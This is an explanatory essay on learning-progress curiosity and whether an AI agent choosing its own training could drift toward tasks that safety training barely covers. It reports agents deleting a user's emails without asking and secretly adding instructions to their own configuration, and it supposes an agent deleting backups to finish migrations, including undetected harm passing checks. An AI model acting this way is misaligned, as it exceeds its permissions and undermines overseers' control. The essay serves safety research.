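# Learning-progress curiosity and the safety of an AI agent's self-chosen training

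## What learning-progress curiosity is and why it raises a safety question

Learning-progress curiosity is a rule for choosing what a learning machine practises. The machine records its results on each kind of task and practises mostly the kind where they have recently improved fastest. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have built versions of the rule since the early 1990s, chiefly because it saves practice by spending little time on tasks that the machine has mastered or cannot yet learn. The rule raises a safety question when an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a command line) uses it to choose its own training. The question is whether the rule would lead the agent to kinds of task that its developers' safety training and safety tests barely cover, and whether practising those tasks would make the agent less safe.

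Suppose a company lets a coding agent draw its own exercises from a large pool. The agent fixes small bugs 98 per cent of the time, the same as last week, and has never solved any of the hardest compiler problems. But its success rate at moving a live database from one server to another has climbed from 20 to 35 per cent in a few days, so the rule gives it more database migrations to practise. Weeks later that rate levels off, and the agent switches to a task where it is now improving faster, perhaps writing scripts that change which employees can log in to which machines. Each step is a sensible way to learn, but nobody decided that the agent should practise ten thousand database migrations. The company's safety work may have dealt mostly with conversations, where the danger is a user who asks for something harmful. Possibly nobody has checked whether the agent will delete a backup in order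 to finish a migration.

### The basic terms

Agents of this kind learn partly by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) gives the standard description. The learner is always in some state and takes an action, and a reward function returns a number. A policy determines how likely the learner is to take each action in each state, and a learning mechanism keeps adjusting the policy to increase future reward. In an agent built on a language model, the policy is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training changes.

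For tasks such as coding and mathematics, developers can use verifiable rewards, which an automatic check computes by running the program or comparing the answer with a known one. These checks are easy to run, and they provide the running success rate for each kind of task that a learning-progress rule needs. But the reward depends only on what the check measures, so a program that passes its tests earns the same reward whether or not the agent deleted the files in a shared folder while working on it.

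Safety training is meant to handle cases like the shared folder by teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, respect limits and avoid harmful side effects. Developers run safety tests to find out whether it worked. Neither the training nor the tests can include every situation. A kind of task has thin safety coverage if it barely appears in either.

A learner's training distribution is the mix of tasks it practises and the share of practice each gets. A curriculum is the order and proportions of those tasks over time. Developers normally set both, but under a learning-progress rule the learner sets them, choosing from the tasks it can reach or invent.

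Psychologists would call such a rule a form of intrinsic motivation, which means doing an activity for its own sake. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of a child doing mathematics homework. The child's motive is intrinsic if they do it because they enjoy mathematics. It is extrinsic if they do it to escape punishment, or because good marks may one day lead to a dream job, even though the second of these motives comes from within the child. For machines, Oudeyer and Kaplan propose a stricter test. An intrinsic reward must depend on the mathematical structure of what the machine senses and does, not on what any of it means, so a drive to find surprising situations qualifies but a drive to find food doesn't.

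They drew no conclusion about safety from this, but one follows fairly directly. A pure learning-progress reward has no term for harm, so the same rise in success rate earns the same reward whether the task is tidying a spreadsheet or breaking into a server. The reward therefore neither discourages dangerous tasks nor favors them for being dangerous.

### From surprise to progress

Learning-progress curiosity grew out of the failure of a simpler idea, which a retrospective review by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber dates to 1990. In the simpler version, a "world model" predicts what will happen next, and a controller chooses actions and earns reward whenever they lead to prediction errors. The controller therefore goes where the predictions are bad. As the world model learns from what happens there, the errors shrink and the reward runs out, so the controller moves on, as if bored.

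This works as long as everything is learnable. Schmidhuber pointed out in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) that in a world with some randomness, the controller settles on whatever is inherently unpredictable, because the errors there never shrink. His remedy was to add a module that estimates how reliable the world model's predictions are, and to reward the controller in proportion to the improvement in that estimate. He tested this in an artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random. The world model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. Random exploration is a weak baseline, and the experiment did not compare the new rule with the old one. Schmidhuber nonetheless claimed that the principle could be used to choose training examples for "any kind of learning system", which would include an AI agent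 that picks its own exercises.

Researchers now call the trouble with randomness the noisy-television problem. If a screen shows only static, no amount of study makes the next frame predictable, so an agent rewarded for its own prediction error collects a high reward for as long as it watches. If an agent is rewarded for learning progress instead, its predictions soon stop improving, though they are still bad. Its reward is then about zero, and it has reason to leave. For an agent choosing among tasks, the equivalent of static is a task whose outcome is mostly luck.

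Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agents had to find a goal at the far end of a nine-room maze, with a reward for reaching it and a curiosity reward for prediction error along the way. No agent ever found the goal with the goal reward alone, but agents typically learned to reach it every time once the curiosity reward was added. The researchers then put a television in the maze and let the agents change the channel. Learning slowed drastically, but in long enough runs some agents did come to reach the goal consistently, unlike the agent in the thought experiment, which stays at the screen for ever. However, the goal reward gave these agents a reason to leave the screen that a purely curious agent would lack.

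*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes a more recent test, this time without a goal. Half of the 900 cells in its grid show fresh random pixels on every visit, and the other half are fully predictable. After 35,000 steps, the agent that followed the old prediction-error rule still had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable cells, close to the error of about 7.07 that no training can remove on the random cells. The agent had apparently learned next to nothing about the predictable half.

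Researchers have also proposed alternatives to learning progress for keeping curious agents from fixating on unpredictable noise. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of an agent transfixed by leaves moving in the wind. It mentions learning progress as a possible solution but sets it aside because no computationally feasible way to measure it was known. Instead, the paper has the agent predict only those features of the world that it can influence. This solves the problem of the leaves, but not that of a television whose remote control the agent holds, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts.

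Learning progress has since become easier to measure. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train a second network to estimate the error that the previous version of the world model would have made, and they reward the agent for the drop from that estimate to the current error. They explain the method's advantage by the fact that progress comes only from reducing epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with more data, and not from aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot reduce.

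Their method does well in noisy environments but is only average in others. In a standard control problem, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, the progress-seeking agent covered 77 per cent of the possible states without noise, and four of its six rivals covered more. With noise added, it covered 67 per cent and beat them all, while one rival fell from 91 per cent to 13. Progress-seeking therefore seems more useful as protection against noise than as a better way to explore in general. But real work is full of noise, and for an agent with verifiable rewards, roughly measuring progress takes little more than counting successes, so developers have reason to want the rule.

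### How the rule makes its own curriculum

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan applied the idea to robotics, aiming to build a machine that develops somewhat as an infant does. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007), they and Hafner warned that a robot that seeks unpredictable outcomes might discover that running fast into a wall produces a bounce it can never quite predict, and keep doing it. They noted that such behaviour can be dangerous as well as useless. Learning progress is the safer rule in this respect because it removes one way for a curious machine to get stuck doing damage.

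They also found that a robot's prediction error can fall sharply without any learning, as when it stops watching a leaf in the wind and turns to a blank wall. Progress therefore has to be measured within one kind of activity, so their system sorts the robot's experience into regions and tracks the errors in each region separately. An agent that chooses among training tasks faces the same problem. A person or procedure has to decide which tasks count as the same kind, and a different grouping can change which tasks the agent practices.

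Progress can also mean improvement in either prediction or competence. The early work used prediction. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe another version, in which the learner sets its own goals and is rewarded for becoming more competent at reaching them. A learner may predict a situation well and still be unable to change it. For an agent that picks training tasks, the relevant quantity is competence, meaning its probability of success on a task.

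Either version produces a sequence of activities. In their 2016 review, Oudeyer and colleagues imagine a learner with four activities, one too easy, one too hard and two learnable at different speeds. The learner ignores the first two, starts with the learnable activity at which it initially improves faster, and switches to the other when its progress levels off. No designer specifies this order. What the learner practises also changes which tasks it can learn next. *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress*, by Lopes, Lang and colleagues, gives the example of a household robot that cannot learn to repair a cupboard until it can handle tools. Once it can, cupboards become interesting to it. Robots in experiments have gone through stages of this sort, sometimes in different orders even when their settings were identical. It is therefore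 hard for a developer to predict what such a learner will practise in its third month.

The safety question gets harder if the agent writes its own exercises. With a fixed pool of tasks, developers can at least read through the pool and ask what their safety training covers. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) applies the learning-progress tradition to agents built on language models, and traces it from Schmidhuber's early work to PowerPlay, his later scheme in which the learner generates its own problems as well as choosing among them.

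### Three settings

The phrase "an agent that chooses its own training" fits three rather different situations.

When a learner picks its own tasks during development, its weights change before its makers release it. After the practice ends, the makers can test the learner, add more safety training, or discard the result. If the practice has made the learner less safe, they may catch the problem, provided that the tests cover the kinds of task on which it became less safe.

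A deployed agent whose weights keep changing has no such pause, because it practices while it is in use. A safety test from the day of release applies only to an earlier version of the model.

Another deployed agent may have fixed weights and accumulate only memory, such as notes, saved scripts and instructions to itself. Strictly speaking, this agent is not being trained, but its behaviour can still change as the memory it reads before acting changes. Experiments that retrain a model apply directly to the learner in development and to the agent whose weights keep changing, but only loosely to this agent.

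Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, place such systems on a continuum from static models, through models with memory, to agents that keep producing novel behaviour without a fixed goal. They argue that most alignment techniques are designed for models that don't change, which developers can train for safety once and then release. If a system keeps changing, a finding that it is safe applies only to when it was tested, and its later behaviour may be unsafe.

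Their position paper has no experiment behind it, but it reports incidents with OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own accounts and machines. One such agent began deleting a user's emails after the software that condenses its working memory dropped an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Nothing in these accounts suggests that either agent was following a learning-progress rule, but they show that an agent's behaviour can change after release without its developers deciding to change it. Some builders of self-improving systems share the concern. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which presents agents that evolve better versions of themselves, describes that work as safe at its present scale but says that scaled-up versions might not be.

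### Four links

The worry about learning-progress curiosity depends on four linked claims, all of which must be true.

1. Selection: the rule picks out certain tasks, those on which competence is changing fastest. This fails if estimates of progress are so noisy that the choices are close to random.
2. Shift: these choices add up to a training distribution noticeably different from the one that developers would have set. A rule can have strong preferences on any given day and still work its way through the whole pool in the long run.
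3. Thin coverage: the tasks that gain practice are ones that safety training and safety tests barely cover.
4. Weakened safety: practice on those tasks makes the model behave less safely, on the tasks themselves or elsewhere.

A learning-progress rule may favour tasks that safety material covers poorly, because models tend to improve quickly where they are still inexperienced, and developers tend to write safety material about uses they already know. This is plausible but needs evidence. It doesn't follow from the rule's definition, since a measure that ignores what tasks mean also ignores their safety coverage and could select well-covered tasks as often as neglected ones. Poor coverage also matters less if safe behaviour learned on familiar tasks carries over to unfamiliar ones.

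More practice does not necessarily weaken safety either. Sheth and colleagues discuss the opposing view that open-ended methods can make models more robust, for example by generating varied attacks to train against. They accept this benefit but say safety analysis is still needed.

Different kinds of study test different links. Theory and experiments with agents that track their own progress bear on selection, and records of what such agents practised bear on shift. Researchers can study coverage by giving a safety-trained model tasks unlike those in its safety training. Measurements of safety before and after further training bear on the last link, as do experiments that change only the mix or order of tasks. No known experiment tests the whole chain in a single system, and a result about one link can leave the others unresolved. For example, finding that a model becomes less safe after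 training on tasks that researchers picked does not show which tasks a learning-progress rule would have picked.

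## What theory says the rule selects

The most exact account of what a learning-progress rule selects comes from worlds small enough to describe completely. In the 2012 paper that gave the example of the household robot and the cupboard, Lopes and colleagues built learning progress into two established exploration methods and asked whether the methods still worked. Their learner tries to predict its world and doesn't set itself goals, but their mathematics still shows fairly precisely what the rule does when the list of things to learn is short and fixed, and which assumptions fail when it isn't.

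### Progress instead of visit counts

The learner in this theory moves among a fixed list of states by choosing from a fixed list of actions. It records what followed each time it took an action in a given state, uses that record to estimate the probability of every outcome, and plans with those estimates. The hard part is knowing when an estimate is good enough to rely on.

R-MAX, one of the two older methods, counts how often the learner has tried each action in each state. Until that count reaches m, the learner plans as if the action gave the highest reward available anywhere, which leads it to try the action. After m tries, it uses the real reward. The other method, the Bayesian exploration bonus, also counts visits, but it adds a bonus of β/(1 + c) to the real reward after c visits, where β is a constant. Both methods assume that every visit makes the learner more certain, and R-MAX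 needs an m high enough for the worst case. For a world of only ten states and five actions, with fairly modest demands on accuracy, Lopes and colleagues put m at more than a million.

They chose to measure how much the learner's latest experience had improved its predictions. The calculation has four steps:

1. Score the model by its loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to what then happened.
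2. Cross-validate the score. Leave out one recorded outcome at a time, fit the model to the rest, and score it on the outcome left out, so that memorised outcomes don't count as good predictions.
3. Repeat the calculation without the last k experiences. The experiments used k = 10.
4. Subtract the loss with all the data from the loss without the last k experiences. The difference is the learning progress.

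A difference near zero means the last ten visits taught the learner very little, so it can stop. Lopes and colleagues also add a margin that grows with the spread of the individual losses, so that one misleading estimate doesn't end exploration too early.

The loss alone would be a poor guide, because it has a floor that the learner doesn't know. A perfect model of a fair coin still has a loss of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and a bad model of something predictable might have the same loss. Subtracting the learner's later loss from its earlier one removes the floor, so a learner that follows progress can leave the noisy television.

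Both methods then use progress in place of the visit count. In the altered R-MAX, the learner plans as if a choice gave the highest reward for as long as progress there stays above a threshold. In the altered bonus method, it adds a bonus of β/(1 + 1/√ζ) to the reward, where ζ (zeta) is the progress. This difference matters for safety, though the paper doesn't discuss it. If an action carries a known penalty, the bonus method adds its bonus to the penalty, so a large enough penalty still keeps the learner away. The altered R-MAX replaces the penalty with the highest reward, so the learner ignores the penalty until progress falls to the threshold.

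### What the guarantee covers

Lopes and colleagues show that in an unchanging world, the expected progress on a choice falls as 1/n² after n visits. The avoidable part of the loss falls roughly as 1/n, so the difference between its values at n − k visits and at n visits is about k/n². Ten times as many visits therefore leave a hundredth of the progress. This also means that 1/√ζ grows in proportion to n, so the new bonus has the same shape as the old one, apart from the margin. In a finite, unchanging world, a learner that follows learning progress behaves much like one that looks for whatever it has tried least, because progress more or less depends only on the visit count.

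Their main theorem states that, with high probability, the altered R-MAX acts noticeably worse than the best possible policy on only a limited number of steps. This limit grows polynomially with the size of the world and the accuracy demanded. The proof first shows that if expected progress is small, the model is close to the truth. It then shows that, once the margin is included, small measured progress implies small expected progress, with a probability that the designer can choose. The learner therefore stops exploring a choice only when it can predict the results well, and the rest of the proof follows the original argument for R-MAX.

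Lopsided practice can only be temporary in such a world, because progress runs out wherever the learner spends its time, and the learner moves on. But the theorem offers no reassurance about accidents, because it limits the number of steps on which the learner does badly and counts a step that wipes a disk the same as a step in the wrong direction.

Lopes and colleagues tested both progress-driven methods in a grid of 25 states, with a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty of 0.1 in several states, and some states where actions had unpredictable results. The shortest path to the goal ran through the unpredictable states, and the best path went round them. Without correct prior information, the progress-driven methods needed only moderately more steps to find the best path than the older methods needed with it. When the older methods had wrong prior information, the progress-driven methods still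 found the best path, but the older methods did not settle on it. They kept exploring states that they already predicted well and neglected others that needed more visits.

In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the effects of the actions in one state along the best path after 900 steps. The counting methods used only the number of times the learner had visited that state, so they never adapted. With the progress-driven methods, measured progress rose again and the learner went back to explore the state. An AI agent that chose its training this way would presumably return to a kind of task whenever a software update or a change in its own abilities altered its results on that task.

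### Why the guarantee lapses

The guarantee doesn't carry over to an agent that can invent tasks or draw on an unlimited supply. The theorem's limit on bad steps grows with the number of states and actions, so if that number is infinite, the theorem no longer limits the number of bad steps. The learner also has to try a choice before it can measure progress there. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) point out in *OMNI*, a paper on agents that learn indefinitely, that nobody can evaluate an agent on every task in an infinite space. In their infinite setting, a language model proposes tasks and the learning-progress rule chooses only among those. What such an agent practises may depend as much on the proposals as on the rule.

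The theorem also assumes that the learner keeps a separate record for every choice, so that a visit to one teaches it nothing about another. A neural network stores everything in the same weights, so practice on one task can raise or lower the success rate on many others. Progress on a task then doesn't depend only on how often the agent has practised it, as it does under the 1/n² law. An agent may show no progress on database migrations for months and then improve quickly because it has learned to read error logs while practising something else.

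If the supply of tasks is endless, a detour may never end, even if progress on each task stops as expected. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that keeps rearranging silverware indefinitely because each slightly new configuration is another task it can learn. Rearranging silverware is harmless, but an agent could also keep learning small variations on changing who may log in to which machine.

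### Progress on goals

For an agent that chooses training tasks, competence takes the place of prediction. The usual definition compares two success rates:

LP(g) = success rate on g now − success rate on g N episodes ago

Here g is a goal or a kind of task. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), a method for agents built on language models, starts from a slightly different quantity, how much the agent would improve on g if it practised from now on. Nobody can observe that in advance, so the method uses recent improvement as a forecast. The forecast lags whenever progress starts or stops suddenly.

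Many versions then take the absolute value, so that a fall in the success rate leads to as much practice as an equal rise. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013) defines the interest of a region of goals this way, so the robot returns to regions where its competence has dropped. According to *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the practical benefit is that a skill that starts to decline gets practice ahead of skills that are improving slowly. This protects against catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones.

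The protection covers only what the learner measures. Refusing to help with a break-in isn't a task in a coding agent's pool, so if further training weakens that refusal, no success rate falls and the rule doesn't respond. Even for tasks in the pool, the protection works only if the agent keeps testing itself. Gaven and colleagues note that some methods update a goal's success rate only when the agent practises that goal, because testing every goal regularly takes too many resources. Performance on a mastered task that gets almost no practice could then fall a long way before the estimate changes.

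The agent uses the estimates to choose what to train on. *CURIOUS* (2018) treats this like choosing among slot machines whose payouts keep changing, with absolute learning progress as the payout. Gaven and colleagues' agent sometimes picks a goal at random and otherwise picks each goal with a probability proportional to the goal's absolute learning progress. The share of random picks falls from 100 per cent to 20 per cent during training.

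An invented example with four groups of tasks shows what proportional choice does without the random picks. The last column gives each group's assumed safety coverage, from 0 (absent from safety training and tests) to 1 (fully represented in them).

| Task group | Success rate, earlier and now | Absolute progress | Share of practice | Assumed safety coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.01 | 3% | 0.9 |
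| Impossible | 0, 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Improving | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.20 | 65% | 0.2 |
| Being forgotten | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.10 | 32% | 0.8 |

The improving group gets about two thirds of the practice, and the group being forgotten gets nearly all the rest. If the rule counted only improvement, the improving group would get 95 per cent.

The table uses exact success rates, but in practice the agent has to estimate them. If it estimates each rate from 100 attempts, a task on which it succeeds half the time and isn't improving will still show an average absolute change of about 0.06 by chance. The average is about 0.025 for a task with a 95 per cent success rate and zero for an impossible task. In a large pool where most tasks aren't improving, this false progress could take up much of the practice. It favours tasks of medium difficulty, much like the learnability scores that some language model developers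 compute from the current success rate.

### How progress and coverage combine

If the agent practised the four groups equally, the average safety coverage of its practice would be 0.60. With the shares in the table it is 0.42.

The general formula takes only a few lines to derive. Write LP for absolute learning progress, s for safety coverage and E for the plain average over groups. Each group's share of practice is its LP divided by the sum of all the LPs. The average coverage of the practised tasks is therefore the sum of s × LP divided by the sum of LP, which is the same as

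E[s × LP] / E[LP]

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. So E[s × LP] equals E[s] × E[LP] + Cov(s, LP), and dividing by E[LP] gives

average coverage of practised tasks = E[s] + Cov(s, LP) / E[LP]

In the example the covariance is about −0.014 and the average progress is 0.0775, so coverage falls by 0.18. Biologists use the same arithmetic, called the Price equation, to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

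If the improving group has a coverage of 0.9 instead of 0.2 and everything else stays the same, the covariance becomes positive. Equal practice would give an average coverage of 0.78, and the rule raises it to 0.87. The agent makes the same choices in both cases, and the sign of the covariance determines whether those choices lead it to thin coverage.

The size of the shift equals the correlation between coverage and progress, multiplied by the standard deviation of coverage and by the standard deviation of progress divided by its mean. Even a strong correlation therefore produces only a small shift if coverage is nearly the same across tasks, or if the agent is improving evenly at all of them. The shift is largest when rapid progress is limited to a few tasks. Choosing some tasks at random reduces the shift in proportion to the share of random picks. If 20 per cent of picks are random, as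 at the end of Gaven and colleagues' training, coverage in the original example would be 0.45 rather than 0.42.

The sign can also change from one week to the next. Suppose the improving group levels off, rising only from 0.50 to 0.52, while practice brings the forgotten group back from 0.70 to 0.80 and the other groups do not change. The recovering group now gets 83 per cent of the practice, and average coverage rises to 0.70, which is better than equal practice would give. A developer who measured the effect in only one of these weeks could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The return to forgotten skills matters in the first week too, because coverage then would have been 0.23 if the rule had counted only improvement.

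These coverage figures are made up. The formula holds for any figures, so it alone gives no reason to expect one sign over the other. Equal practice is only a convenient baseline, since a developer's own mix of tasks might already favour thinly covered ones. A low average also doesn't mean that the agent becomes less safe. A separate theorem covers safety drift, the change in a model's measured safety between the start and the end of further training.

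### Which sign to expect

One reason to expect a negative covariance is that developers tend to concentrate both training and safety work on familiar tasks. The agent has little progress left to make on these tasks, so it stops practicing them. This reasoning holds only while the agent retains its old skills. In the example, a performance drop of ten percentage points was enough for a well-covered group of tasks to return and take up a third of the practice.

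An agent may also gain new abilities before anyone has written tests for them. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a humanoid robot that chose its own goals by learning progress. While practising hand movements, it knocked into a joystick. It then practised with the joysticks, found that one of them moved a toy crane, and learned to use the crane to push a ball that it couldn't reach. This all happened within a few hours, and tests prepared beforehand for arm movements would not have covered use of the crane.

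*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, says that the range of possible behaviours may quickly become too large for the experimenter to handle, and calls this "perhaps the most interesting feature of such agents". It adds that tests on held-out goals are biased towards what the experimenter considers relevant. So test coverage may well lag behind the agent's abilities. This matters more the longer the lag, and much less if the developer can pause training while tests catch up.

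Some versions of the rule are designed to select unfamiliar tasks more often. Zhang and colleagues rescale success rates so that changes at low rates count for more, partly because tasks with low success are more likely to be new to the agent. The agent then practises a task more if its success rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent than if it rises from 90 to 95. If new tasks also have thin coverage, this rescaling makes the covariance more negative.

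There are also good reasons to expect little effect, or the opposite effect. A task without an automatic check has no success rate, so the agent can't show progress on it and won't choose it. Handling a confidential complaint well is hard to check automatically, so an agent with verifiable rewards would probably never choose that task. A person who writes a check for a task has thought about the task, but may have thought only about success. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated kitchen, the language model GPT-4 invents the tasks and writes the code that checks them, so there may be no person who has thought about a particular task.

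Developers can also limit the pool of tasks an agent chooses from. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) discuss AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, ordered by their potential for learning. Its new abilities began to tail off after about a month, which they attribute to the limits of the task space and of the agent's neural network. Developers can't read through 25 billion tasks, but if they know how a program generates them, they can rule out whole classes of dangerous ones. For example, an agent can't practice deleting backups in a game world that has none.

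Two other considerations favour a zero or positive sign. Tasks far beyond the agent's ability show no progress, however thin their coverage, so the rule doesn't select the most exotic tasks until the agent can make progress on them. And if an agent spends its time on minor variations, as with the silverware, the new tasks probably have about the same coverage as the old ones.

A negative covariance seems most likely when an agent writes both its tasks and the checks on them, and least likely when it chooses from a fixed pool that its developers assembled together with the safety tests. With a fixed pool, developers can compute the covariance during training. The agent already records its progress on each group of tasks, so they would only have to rate each group's coverage.

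If the result were bad, developers could change the sampling weights. Zhang and colleagues multiply a task's weight by 0.001 when a language model judges the task boring, and a developer could similarly multiply each weight by the task's safety coverage. In the original example, this would raise average coverage from 0.42 to 0.62, but it would cut the improving group's share from 65 to 31 per cent, so the agent would lose much of its fastest learning.

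### If safe completion counts as competence

So far, competence has meant finishing the task. A developer could define it more narrowly as finishing the task without doing harm. Suppose the improving group consists of database migrations. The agent's success rate has risen from 0.30 to 0.50, mostly because it has begun deleting backups that were in the way. Its rate of safe completions has risen only from 0.27 to 0.30. Under the narrower definition, progress in this group is 0.03 instead of 0.20, and its share of practice falls from 65 to 21 per cent. If the other groups' figures stay the same, the average coverage of practised tasks becomes 0.68 instead of 0.42.

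Because the rule uses the absolute value of learning progress, it now also favours tasks on which safe completions are falling. If they fell from 0.27 to 0.10 on migrations while total completions rose, the agent would get more migrations to practise. The extra practice helps only if the training reward also depends on safe completion. If the developer uses the narrow definition to choose tasks but still rewards every completed migration, the rule will keep giving the agent the task on which its reward encourages it to delete backups.

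The check also has to detect the harm. An undetected deletion counts as a safe completion, so an agent that got better at deleting things undetected would appear to be making progress. Writing a reliable check for a kind of task is itself a way of covering it, so this remedy is easiest to apply where coverage is already good. Still, it turns a vague worry about self-chosen training into a specific job, writing a harm check before a new kind of task enters the pool.

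### Novelty and the limits of testing

Theoretical warnings about agents that direct their own learning are mostly about novelty, not learning progress. The two nearly coincide in a finite, unchanging world, because the 1/n² law makes progress depend on the number of visits. They can also coincide in practice. In *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (2023), an agent had to choose which of the goals it had reached, often by accident, to learn from. The aim was to choose the goals with the highest expected learning progress. Favouring rarely reached goals worked well as a substitute, and better than choosing at random or learning from all the goals reached.

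Novelty and learning progress lead to different goals when the environment contains noise. In *GRIMGEP* (2020), agents chose goals in an environment with a television, and those that chose by novelty kept setting goals that showed the active screen. Grouping the goals into clusters and choosing among clusters by absolute learning progress improved all three methods tested. When the agent chose among the clusters uniformly instead, it still picked many goals from the television's room.

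Progress can also come without novelty. An agent that relearns a forgotten skill or improves from 60 to 90 per cent on a standard benchmark is making progress on something its developers know well. An argument about endless novelty therefore applies to a learning-progress agent only to the extent that its progress leads it to something new.

Hughes and colleagues define the kind of system these arguments concern. They call a system open-ended for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable. The output is novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, something harder to predict always comes later, and it is learnable if the observer predicts it better the longer they watch. Television static isn't open-ended, because an observer who has learned its statistics finds nothing new in it. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary channels isn't open-ended either, because past channels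 don't help to predict the next.

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" argues that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, since it has to make discoveries that nobody has made before. The paper holds that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't be open-ended, because an observer could eventually learn everything in the dataset. It concludes that the model has to generate its own experience and learn to choose what it learns from. Its examples include agents that choose tasks by their learning potential, such as AdA.

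In the same paper, Hughes and colleagues take the dangers of open-ended systems seriously. These systems often have no explicit objective that a person could edit, and they are unpredictable by design. An agent that acts on its discoveries could do harm before anyone understands them. But Hughes and colleagues treat safety and usefulness as largely the same problem. If people can no longer follow what a system produces, its output is no longer learnable for them, so the system is no longer open-ended in the sense that makes it valuable. This gives developers a good reason to want systems that people can follow, but it doesn't prevent anyone from building other kinds.

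Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition in *Position*, the conference version of their argument, and draw the gloomier conclusion that safety tests go out of date. They base this on the novelty condition, which implies that a novel system will always go on to produce something less predictable. In their account, an observer estimates the expected harm of each future product from everything seen so far. Approval fails when an earlier product's risk is acceptable and a later one's is not.

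The argument is weakest where it moves from unpredictable to dangerous. The definition guarantees that some later product will be harder to predict, but that product could be harmless, such as an unusual chess opening. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge this gap in a parallel argument, where they say that novelty and learnability alone don't imply alignment with human values. The argument about danger also has no timescale, so it would apply equally to a system that exceeded the acceptable risk in a week and to one that took a century.

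The observer in the novelty condition has stopped learning, but under the other half of the definition, an observer who keeps watching keeps getting better at prediction. The argument is therefore strong against a single round of testing before release but much weaker against continued testing. Sheth and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation, with benchmarks that change along with the system. Their disagreement with Hughes and colleagues is therefore only about whether people can learn about a system as fast as it changes.

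Sheth and colleagues doubt that they can. They describe a three-way trade-off among speed, novelty and safety, and assert without proof that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days while its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. Security lagged behind growth in this case, but that doesn't show that the trade-off was unavoidable.

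The remedies Sheth and colleagues propose include a budget for how much may change from one product to the next, and a rule that keeps exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe. For an agent that picks training tasks, either would limit how far a new task could differ from those its developers had tested. The argument applies least to an agent with a bounded pool of tasks, where novelty runs out as it did for AdA. An agent that keeps inventing tasks and learning from them is much closer to what Sheth and colleagues have in mind.

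Self-chosen practice can leave gaps even in a small and completely familiar world. Programs in the style of AlphaZero learn the board game Go by playing against themselves, so their opponent improves as they do, and they reach a superhuman level. Yet researchers found strategies, simple enough for amateurs to learn, that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero. The programs had evidently never learned to handle the positions these strategies create. Hughes and colleagues conclude that "novelty and learnability give no guarantee of coverage". A program's record against itself would not have revealed the gap, and a coding agent could likewise have gaps that don't show up in its rising success rates on the tasks it picks.

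## Experiments with agents that measure their own learning progress

Researchers have built robots, game-playing agents and a small language model that choose what to practise by learning progress. Their records of what each one practised show which tasks this rule selects and how far it shifts the training distribution. None of the experiments measured safety, but in each one somebody had to decide what the agent could practise, and the agent stayed out of trouble mainly because of those decisions.

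### The Playground Experiment

In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004) put an AIBO, Sony's dog-shaped robot, on a baby's playmat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. Its three movements were turning its head, bashing with a leg, and crouching to bite. Five numbers between 0 and 1 set details such as how hard it bashed or how deep it crouched. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it.

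About once a second, the robot chose an action and predicted the next sensor readings. It started with no information about how actions and readings were connected. It had to discover, for example, that bashing makes something swing only if a toy is in the way, and that its sensors detect the swinging only if its head is turned in the same direction.

Oudeyer and colleagues call their version of the rule Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. It works in five steps:

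1. Store each situation and action together with the sensor readings that followed. To predict a new result, find the most similar stored case and assume that the same thing will happen.
2. Start with all cases in one region. When a region holds more than 50 cases, split it in two so that the results within each part are as alike as possible.
3. Keep a separate list of prediction errors for each region. After a split, both new regions inherit the old list.
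4. Average the errors over a recent stretch of the list and subtract the result from the average over an earlier stretch. The difference is the region's learning progress.
5. Sample some possible actions, find the region that each belongs to, and take the action whose region shows the most progress. Typically, one action in five is random instead.

The list for a region grows only when the robot acts in that region, so consecutive entries may be minutes apart, with other activities in between. This prevents the robot from measuring false progress when it turns from a moving leaf to a blank wall.

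In a typical run, the robot began by moving randomly for a short time. It then almost stopped biting and bashing and spent most of its time looking around, mainly at places where there was no toy. Next it bit and bashed often, but mostly at the air. After that it turned towards the toys, but bit or bashed them without matching the action to the toy. Finally it learned which action suited which toy, and at times it matched them 30 times as often as a robot acting at random.

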